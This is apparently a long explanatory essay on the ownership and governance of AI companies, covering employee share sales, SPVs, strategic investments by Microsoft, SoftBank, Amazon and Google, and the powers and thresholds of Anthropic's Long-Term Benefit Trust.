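Sellers can stack these claims. An investor might own part of an SPV that owns part of another SPV, which has a forward contract with an Anthropic employee. If the employee refuses to deliver the shares, the investor has to hope that the first SPV's manager will press the second's to sue. The investor may also pay a fee at each level, as the newsletter OnlyCFO complains.

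A special purpose vehicle (SPV) can let a manager with little of their own money in the company control the votes of hundreds of investors. Under a forward contract, an employee continues to vote shares whose future gains belong to someone else.

These arrangements also weaken a company's control over who invests in it. Anthropic reportedly kept Saudi bidders out of the FTX sale, but it would have had trouble finding out whether a Saudi investor had money in someone else's SPV. Such an investor would profit if Anthropic's value rose, but would get no vote or inside information unless the SPV's manager shared them. So an indirect purchase is a poor way to influence a safety decision, though it might help a government or rival that has a private understanding with the manager.

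### Company warnings and disputed shares

In the summer of 2025, the brokerage Robinhood offered European customers tokens linked to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presented them as a way to invest in companies that are typically open only to the very wealthy. According to eWeek, OpenAI responded that the tokens were "not OpenAI equity" and that it had not approved any transfer.

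Under the general policy that OpenAI (2025) set out that July, nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and OpenAI treats any attempt to do so as void. The policy covers sales through SPVs, tokens and forward contracts, and OpenAI warned that a breach could also invalidate the underlying shares. The policy counts a pledge as a transfer, so SoftBank would have needed OpenAI's consent before offering its shares to lenders as collateral, unless its investment agreement already allowed it.

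Anthropic's rule is similar, but consent must come from the board. Anthropic (2026) says that its bylaws restrict both preferred and common stock, that it does not permit SPVs to acquire either, and that it will not recognise the buyer in an unapproved sale as a stockholder. It first published this warning in February 2026 and expanded it in May, naming eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive.

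The expanded warning alarmed people who thought they already owned Anthropic shares. "Are we screwed?" one wrote in a chat group for family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026). Forge and Hiive said that they handle only transfers the company has approved. Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name and added a warning to its own Anthropic listing, Quartz (2026) reported. By August Anthropic was naming only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, though it said that dropping a firm from the list did not mean approving it. In May Anthropic had also said that anyone selling its shares to the general public was likely either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless, but by August it had removed the reference to fraud.

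Anthropic's legal position is probably weaker than the word "void" suggests. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) points out that under Delaware law, a restriction adopted after someone has acquired shares generally binds that person only if they agree to it. An early investor who never agreed might be free to sell. With a forward contract, the company has no transfer to refuse until the delivery date, and Axios calls such deals nearly impossible for companies to police.

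The unqualified statement about SPVs is also hard to reconcile with the FTX sale, in which SPVs bought shares that are presumably valid. OnlyCFO notes that Anthropic's warning does not mention those SPVs. An investor reading the warning could not tell a legitimate SPV from a worthless one.

Axios predicted that Anthropic would do little to enforce its rules, since a fight with many small holders could have delayed the listing. No lawsuit over a voided transfer is publicly known. Any disputes that reach court may well be between buyers and sellers. Many employees are under a lockup, an agreement not to sell for a period after a listing, and cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Those who sold forward at a $350 billion valuation will then have to hand over shares worth several times what they were paid, and some may try to avoid this by citing a company policy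 that declares the contract void.

### Shares given to charity

Employees can also give their shares away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company would add about $53 billion. The match reduces other shareholders' portion of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors.

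The company matches employees' donations with Anthropic Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If a long-serving employee gives a charity 100 Class A shares, the charity gets the economic rights of 400 shares and the votes of 100. The 300 matching shares will generally gain votes when the charity sells them to outsiders. The gifts will add voting shares to the market over many years, but the public's 49.9% of the general vote will stay the same and be spread across more shares.

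Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes legal ownership of the gift and lets the donor recommend grants. The charity would normally vote the donated shares. But a contract can give the vote to someone else, as it does for the two charities whose shares Dario Amodei votes under the proxies that Rijo found. There is no public sign that Anthropic requires the same of every charity that receives staff shares.

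Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. The pledge would have been worth about $21 billion in January 2026, when Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg reported that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the listing price of $83. Canelakes found that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They would lose little power by keeping the pledge, because their controlling vote comes from the separate Class F share.

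Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, both early backers of Anthropic, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, AsiaOne reported. They have not named the nonprofit, and how it votes any voting shares is not public.

The staff and founder pledges, together with a fund to which Anthropic has contributed 5% of its own shares, would dedicate roughly 20% of the company to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Donors who have given shares away no longer get richer when the price rises, which ought to make it easier for them to support delaying a model. But the causes they favour still gain, and a donor who believes that an extra billion dollars would save many lives may care more about the share price than someone who wanted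 the money for themselves. Some of the money will probably go to organisations that study AI safety, and those that come to rely on Anthropic stock will have a reason to criticise Anthropic less. Both effects are conjecture, since most of the shares have not yet changed hands.

### Votes, money and the freedom to leave

Tenders have so far moved little voting power from staff to funds. The two largest, at OpenAI and Anthropic, each covered less than 2% of the company. The buyers could not have elected most of the directors with those shares, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose them. Repeated tenders could add up, and a fund might vote for faster releases where an engineer would not, but there is no public record of a shareholder vote that split this way.

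Anthropic employees can also sell all their Class A shares and keep some votes, because they hold a separate limited-vote stock, Class E, which according to the prospectus has no economic rights. Those votes may matter, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The effect on employees' incentives may be much larger. When OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023, his removal had put a pending tender at risk. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei has worried that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission. Smalera argues that tenders have become a form of pay, and an employee who expects another one next year has reason to want a high valuation and managers who will organise the sale.

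A completed sale has the opposite effect, because someone who has already made $30 million needs the next launch less than a colleague whose savings are all in the company's shares. Anthropic's staff mostly chose to keep their shares in April 2026, so they went into the listing with more money dependent on the share price than if they had sold. The amounts are reasonably well documented, but nobody has shown that they changed what any employee said about a particular model.

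Selling shares can also make it easier for employees to leave and to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and its documents let it cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the terms after they became public, and Altman said it had never cancelled anyone's earned equity. An employee who had already sold shares in a tender had less to lose under such terms, because the company could cancel only the equity they still held. Former employees could sell in OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 tenders, so leaving did not in itself exclude them.

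Some people may have spoken more freely as a result, but there is no good evidence of how many. Former OpenAI staff who still have shares need the company's consent to sell them, and will probably have to wait for a company-organised tender or a listing. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if no contract requires their silence. At Anthropic this dependence should mostly end when the lockup does, because former employees can then sell on Nasdaq without asking the board. Those who join a rival will lose their Class E shares, so they will lose a vote but no money.

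## Cloud, chip and finance companies as investors

A fund that buys an engineer's shares makes money only if the shares rise in value. Amazon also makes money from Anthropic by renting it much of the computing power that Claude needs and by collecting a fee when customers buy access to Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. Strategic investors like these have put far more money into AI companies than employees have taken out in tenders. They usually buy new shares from the company itself, and most of the special terms they have negotiated do not concern votes.

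### Why suppliers invest without votes

By the autumn of 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Amazon's profit margin were 30%, those purchases would earn it $33 billion. Amazon also profits when Anthropic's shares rise, and neither source of income depends on having a vote. Its accounts for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly gains on Anthropic, according to the Chinese business report *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026).

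Voting shares could be a drawback for these investors. Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both develop models of their own. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had finished paying $50 billion for roughly 5% of OpenAI by the end of July 2026. A company that helped to elect the directors of two competing developers would attract attention from competition authorities, and the US requirement to notify those authorities before a large share purchase applies to voting shares. The AI company's founders also have a reason to prefer non-voting shares, which raise money without weakening their control.

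Suppliers that invest in AI companies bargain for contract terms. A purchase commitment obliges the AI company to spend a minimum amount, whether or not it uses the capacity. Staged financing lets the investor hold back part of its money until the company reaches a target. A licence can let the investor use the company's models. An exclusivity or consent clause prevents the company from dealing with certain other parties unless the investor agrees. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI have contained most of these terms.

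### Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Profits above the limits would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Fortune reported that the deal also gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work and restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Microsoft later raised its total commitment to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026.

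Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it had no vote when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the computing power and the licence to continue much of OpenAI's work. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to accept. The board might have lost the dispute anyway, but the offer made it much easier for the staff to threaten to leave.

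After Altman returned to OpenAI, Microsoft got an observer's seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, saying it was satisfied with the new board's progress. It kept its licence, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its computing contracts.

OpenAI then gradually loosened the exclusivity. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could build its own computing capacity, mainly for research and training. In October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's stake was now roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% if OpenAI had not recently sold shares to others, and later sales have probably diluted it further. It does not let Microsoft choose directors, because the OpenAI Foundation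 appoints them all.

OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider. According to OpenAI's announcement, Azure remained the only cloud through which other companies could build OpenAI's models into their software, although Fortune described the change as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

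The October 2025 agreement also took some power from OpenAI's nonprofit board. Under the earlier terms, the board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that this decision would effectively have ended the partnership. The new agreement requires an independent panel of experts to verify the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, thus negotiated a check on the board's power to cut off its access to OpenAI's most powerful models. Microsoft's licence to models and products now runs through 2032 and includes models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not define those guardrails.

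Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI would no longer stop the payments. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI had contracts with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses by then.

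Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology may matter more for safety than its stake. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research cover models meant only for research or internal use, until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. If OpenAI kept a dangerous model for internal use only, Microsoft might still have rights to it. Holding 27% of the votes in an ordinary company would not give a shareholder a comparable right. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt OpenAI's own releases, but the public summaries do not establish whether Microsoft could release a halted model itself, or whether the April revision changed Microsoft's research rights.

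### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI had a strong financial reason to finish its 2025 negotiations with Microsoft by the end of the year. On 31 March, SoftBank had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion that it planned to pass on to co-investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get the first $10 billion in April. The size of the second payment depended on whether OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

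| | If OpenAI met the deadline | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

An economic waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, including any limits on what each investor can receive. Recapitalising OpenAI's waterfall meant replacing the capped claims with shares more like those of an ordinary company. SoftBank would then get preferred shares, with the right to recover its money before common shareholders if OpenAI failed or another company bought it.

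SoftBank was in effect offering OpenAI up to $20 billion for a change in governance that others would have to approve. Its condition was about money. It did not mention safety or require the nonprofit to give up control, and the nonprofit kept it. But OpenAI could not change how it divided its profits without reopening its whole legal structure. To do that, it needed Microsoft's support, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan in court.

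OpenAI was planning to restructure well before its agreement with SoftBank. When the restructuring finished in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had been investigating the plans for a year and a half. But SoftBank's deadline made delay more expensive for OpenAI, which probably strengthened the position of everyone whose approval it needed. Microsoft, for example, could see from SoftBank's announcement how much OpenAI stood to lose if the two companies failed to agree in time. The attorneys general could also ask for more, and Bonta said he had secured concessions on safety. A deadline that an investor set for financial reasons may therefore have helped public officials get safety terms, although it also gave OpenAI's board less freedom to walk away.

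OpenAI completed the recapitalisation with two months to spare. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors contributed another $11 billion. OpenAI had already made the change SoftBank wanted by February 2026, when SoftBank promised a further $30 billion subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

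### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, but neither can vote for a director because both hold Class N shares. The table combines their stakes after the listing, from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), with their contract terms, from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
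| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Least that Anthropic must spend | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $114.5 billion by July 2033 |
| Further financing, as of October 2026 | up to $15 billion | up to $20 billion |
| Main condition | new computing capacity | revenue targets |
| Contractual limit on the stake | 12% | 14.99% |

Each investor can waive its own limit on ownership of Anthropic, so the limits may serve the investors' legal or accounting needs more than they protect Anthropic's independence. Amazon's stake after the listing was above 12%, so either Amazon waived its limit or the contract measures the stake differently.

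Before the listing, the limit kept $6.2 billion of Amazon's older, interest-free loans from turning into shares. Amazon could have recovered that money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. An investor that is also a business partner can collect a debt this way without waiting for a cash repayment.

Holding back a model for safety reasons is more likely to delay Anthropic's further financing from Google than from Amazon. Amazon provides its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and holding back a model would not by itself affect those milestones. Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, which a delayed release could reduce. For example, suppose the target was $70 billion and Anthropic was on course for $72 billion. If it held back a model that would have brought in $4 billion,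 it would miss the target, and Google could defer its payment.

The targets are secret. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, but Rijo found that it blacked them out in the contracts it published. Accounts also differ on how much money depends on the targets. Rijo's figure is $30 billion, while Zinner puts the undrawn amount at $20 billion. The difference may be money that Google had already paid. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, of which only $5 billion came from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026).

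Chip companies make similar arrangements. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The letter did not oblige either company to go ahead, and in early 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to pay for equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of cash when rent is due. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", which brings the same debt to about $1.14 billion. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), citing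 Reuters, reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

### The private sale beside Anthropic's listing

When Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of new Class N shares to seven technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. They paid the same price as the public, $83 a share. Each company committed separately, and the sale depended on the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the new shares amounted to around 1.7% of the company.

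Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, some of them through partners. The other two, Micron and TSMC, make components that the whole industry uses. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Nvidia up to $10 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Micron had joined the May 2026 round. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, was apparently a new shareholder. Amazon did not take part.

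About $12.5 billion of the $26 billion came from earlier commitments by Google and AMD, and about $13.5 billion was additional. Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The $2.5 billion that AMD paid in November counts toward that total. AMD will owe nothing more until Anthropic reaches milestones that unlock more than $2.5 billion in total, and will then pay at most another $2.5 billion.

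The exchange still helped Anthropic. Before the sale, Google could have deferred some of its money if revenue disappointed, and AMD could have waited until its chips were running. Afterwards, Anthropic had $12.5 billion that neither investor could hold back. But it gave up shares immediately for money it might have drawn later, perhaps at a higher share price.

The sale reduced the public shareholders' portion of future profits but did not dilute their votes, at least until the seven companies sell their shares to outsiders.

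### Influence without votes

Anthropic's strategic investors have very little formal control. Delaware law guarantees them only a few votes, mainly on charter changes that would specifically harm their class of shares, and none on a decision to delay a model. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing, delivery and unpaid rent, but Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights "does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic".

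The argument that these investors have influence anyway rests on Anthropic's need for computing power. EconoTimes reported that a handful of cloud companies and other suppliers provided most of its capacity under long-term contracts in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for about 44% of revenue. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $70.7 billion of its total commitments falls due within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. A supplier that delivered late, or charged much more for the next batch of chips, could harm Anthropic more than a shareholder with 14% of the votes could.

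Anthropic replies that it has several competing suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it can direct work to whichever hardware offers the best price and performance. In its prospectus, it describes its capacity as a "single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". All three large cloud companies also sell access to Claude, so if one turned a customer away, the customer could go to another.

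OpenAI's experience supports this argument. When Microsoft was its only computing provider, OpenAI accepted limits on whom it could raise money from and where it could sell its models. By October 2025 it had arranged large deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others, and Altman put the company's total obligations at $1.4 trillion. Over the same period, Microsoft gave up several exclusive rights in turn. Microsoft had less bargaining power once OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere, though it may have had other reasons to give up these rights, including the large sums OpenAI promised to spend on Azure.

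Anthropic can't easily replace one supplier with another. It must pay its minimums to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic moved all its work from Amazon to Google after a quarrel, it would still owe Amazon the full $110 billion, subject to some adjustments. Google would also need enough spare chips. Anthropic could resist one supplier for a while, but it would probably have to pay for the same capacity twice.

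Competition between suppliers also protects Anthropic only from demands that the suppliers do not share. Amazon would like Anthropic to use Amazon's chips, and Google would like it to use Google's, so Anthropic can resist either company by turning to the other. But all the suppliers benefit when Anthropic releases better models, wins more customers and rents more computing power. A long pause for safety reasons would hurt all seven supplier-investors, so having seven instead of one does not make opposition to a pause less likely. Anthropic's managers would know what the investors wanted even if the investors did not coordinate.

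The suppliers also depend on the AI companies. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox brought in. 陆 estimates that OpenAI may have provided around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. Microsoft could hardly cut OpenAI off over a disagreement about a release without damaging its own business, so open threats are unlikely. The quieter pressure remains, because a supplier that has built data centres for one customer badly needs that customer to keep growing.

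Anthropic was in a better position to resist such pressure after its listing. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than its commitments for the following year. The $10 billion that Google could still hold back is small by comparison. But Anthropic's commitments run for many years and far exceed its cash. It will have to cover them from revenue or by raising more money, and its suppliers are among the few companies that can provide tens of billions of dollars at once.

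Suppliers could also push for more caution. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers, who would complain to them if it caused serious damage. Anthropic announced that all three had joined it in proposing a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They might therefore support a short delay to fix a dangerous flaw but object to a long one.

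A supplier does not need shares to have this kind of influence. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, develops competing models and did not take part in the private sale. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from it, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months. Amazon holds a 14.6% stake, but its long contract appears to make such a withdrawal much harder. If Amazon sold all its shares, Anthropic would lose a non-voting shareholder but would still depend on Amazon's data centres until 2036.

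Outsiders would struggle to detect pressure from a supplier, because it could come up in a negotiation over prices or delivery dates and no public filing would record it. The filings are incomplete even on basic facts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were identified by name on both sides. Akamai, for instance, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai as the other party. Less is public about OpenAI, which filed confidentially for an IPO in 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Outsiders know about its agreements with Microsoft and SoftBank mainly from short announcements by the companies themselves.

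## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Amazon and Google cannot vote for any of Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them, and its trustees own no Anthropic stock. If the trust can use this power freely, the sale of a large stake in Anthropic should have little effect on who supervises the chief executive. But Anthropic gave shareholders a way to overrule the trust, and at first outsiders could not tell how hard that would be to use.

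### How Anthropic set up the trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its 2021 Series A. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it with outside lawyers in the meantime. Anthropic announced the result in 2023, after its Series C round. It had amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds and which let it elect a number of directors that would rise over time. It also gave investors in Series C and later rounds a director of their own.

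Anthropic argued that public benefit status lets directors consider the public, but only shareholders can hold them to account by electing, removing or suing them. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with no interest in the share price. It expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events, not daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they might make sure that managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

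Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue an aim instead. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance competing interests as the law already requires its directors to do. A trustee who wanted to stop every risky release regardless of the consequences would therefore probably have a weak legal case.

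A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues did not give the percentage or the period. Anthropic and these shareholders, whom the trustees might have to oppose, can therefore take the trustees to court, but members of the public cannot.

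The trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares, which had a very small financial claim. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic merged them on 17 September 2026 into a single share, which has no economic rights. The merger did not change the trust's power, which comes from being the only holder of Class T shares.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Zach Robinson, who then ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now observes OpenAI's board. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about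 new trustees but make the final choice themselves. They hold no equity, and according to Anthropic they are paid only for their time and service.

The trust has often been short of members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust had replaced neither by the middle of that year. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined that summer. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two empty seats in October (Kahn, 2026). Judging by the announced appointments, the trust has not had five members at once since 2023.

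The other empty seat was Cuéllar's. He left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, about seven months after joining the trust, which is meant to be independent of Anthropic's managers. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But the rule against owning shares does not cover job prospects, and a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid conflict with the people who would hire them.

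The departures also changed the trustees' expertise. Christiano had spent his career on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. By October 2026 the four trustees were Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can recognise a good director without understanding model training, but Anthropic's safety framework now also requires the trust to approve some risk reports and their outside reviewers, which is much harder to do well without technical knowledge.

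### From one director to four

The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two from July 2024 and three from that November. Summaries of this schedule conflict because some give the latest possible date for the third seat and others the actual one. The charter, as quoted in a comment on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, let the trust elect the third director from the "Final Phase-In Date", the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority two and a half years before the deadline.

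The trust was much slower to use its rights. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, came next. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, later joined a board made up of Kreps, Hastings, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops infers this by elimination, which would mean the trust had elected three of the six directors.

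The trust first held a majority of the seven board seats on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director. It had gained the right to a majority about 17 months earlier. Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty in early October. In the three years after Anthropic announced the trust, the trust's directors outnumbered the others for only a few weeks.

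The empty seat mattered because the chief executive, if he is a director, gets an extra vote to break ties. If the three trust-elected directors had voted against Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi, Dario Amodei's extra vote would have decided the result. He could not use it where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would presumably still have failed. The trust could have ended this disadvantage at any time by filling the seat, and it has not explained why it took so long.

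Directors do not have to vote as the trustees wish once they are on the board. The trust's influence over them comes from its power to remove them and elect replacements. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees can advise but have no authority over daily management or strategy.

### Notice of a sale

Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. From July 2024, under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust five days before any sale or transfer of shares that carried at least half of all votes. The trustees could use those days to object or to replace directors who supported the deal. According to loops, the actions that require notice under the September 2026 charter include transfers of a majority of the shares and of a sufficiently capable AI model.

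A right to notice is weaker than a veto, and the 50% threshold was high. An investor who bought 20% of the votes, and then another 20% a year later, would not have triggered it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who examined the charter for his site AI Lab Watch, would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did not know how costly that would be. Five days is also very little time for the trustees to find and elect new directors, unless they already have candidates.

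Some accounts describe the trust as more powerful. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block major decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The Class T share carries no vote on such decisions. The trust could block one through its directors or through its right to approve certain risk reports, but that right comes from a company policy that Anthropic has revised several times this year. An unpublished agreement may also give the trust more power.

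### The thresholds for overruling the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large they had to be. Stein-Perlman found the thresholds in 2024, when he obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the relevant parts in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch.

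Shareholders could meet the charter's test by winning separate votes in three groups or by winning one very large majority of all the votes. Both became harder a year after the Final Phase-In Date.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes, all three required** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | a majority | at least 50% |
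| Other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| **Or one combined vote** | | |
| All votes, not counting Class T | at least 75% | at least 85% |

Neither calculation included non-voting preferred stock. The percentages were of the shares outstanding, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. A March 2025 version of the charter kept these thresholds.

Under the earlier charter, at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, also had to approve any change to the Class T provisions. If the trust had filled all three of its seats, at least two of its directors would have had to agree to weaken it. If it had filled only two, only one would have had to agree. By electing directors slowly, the trust therefore weakened its protection against shareholders as well as its influence over managers.

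### Who could meet or block a threshold

For example, suppose a company with these rules has 1,000 shares, of which 400 have no votes and 600 have one vote each.

| Voting shares | Votes | Needed in the separate votes | Enough to block the separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' common | 200 | 150 | 51 |
| Series A preferred | 60 | 30 | 31 |
| Other voting preferred | 240 | 180 | 61 |
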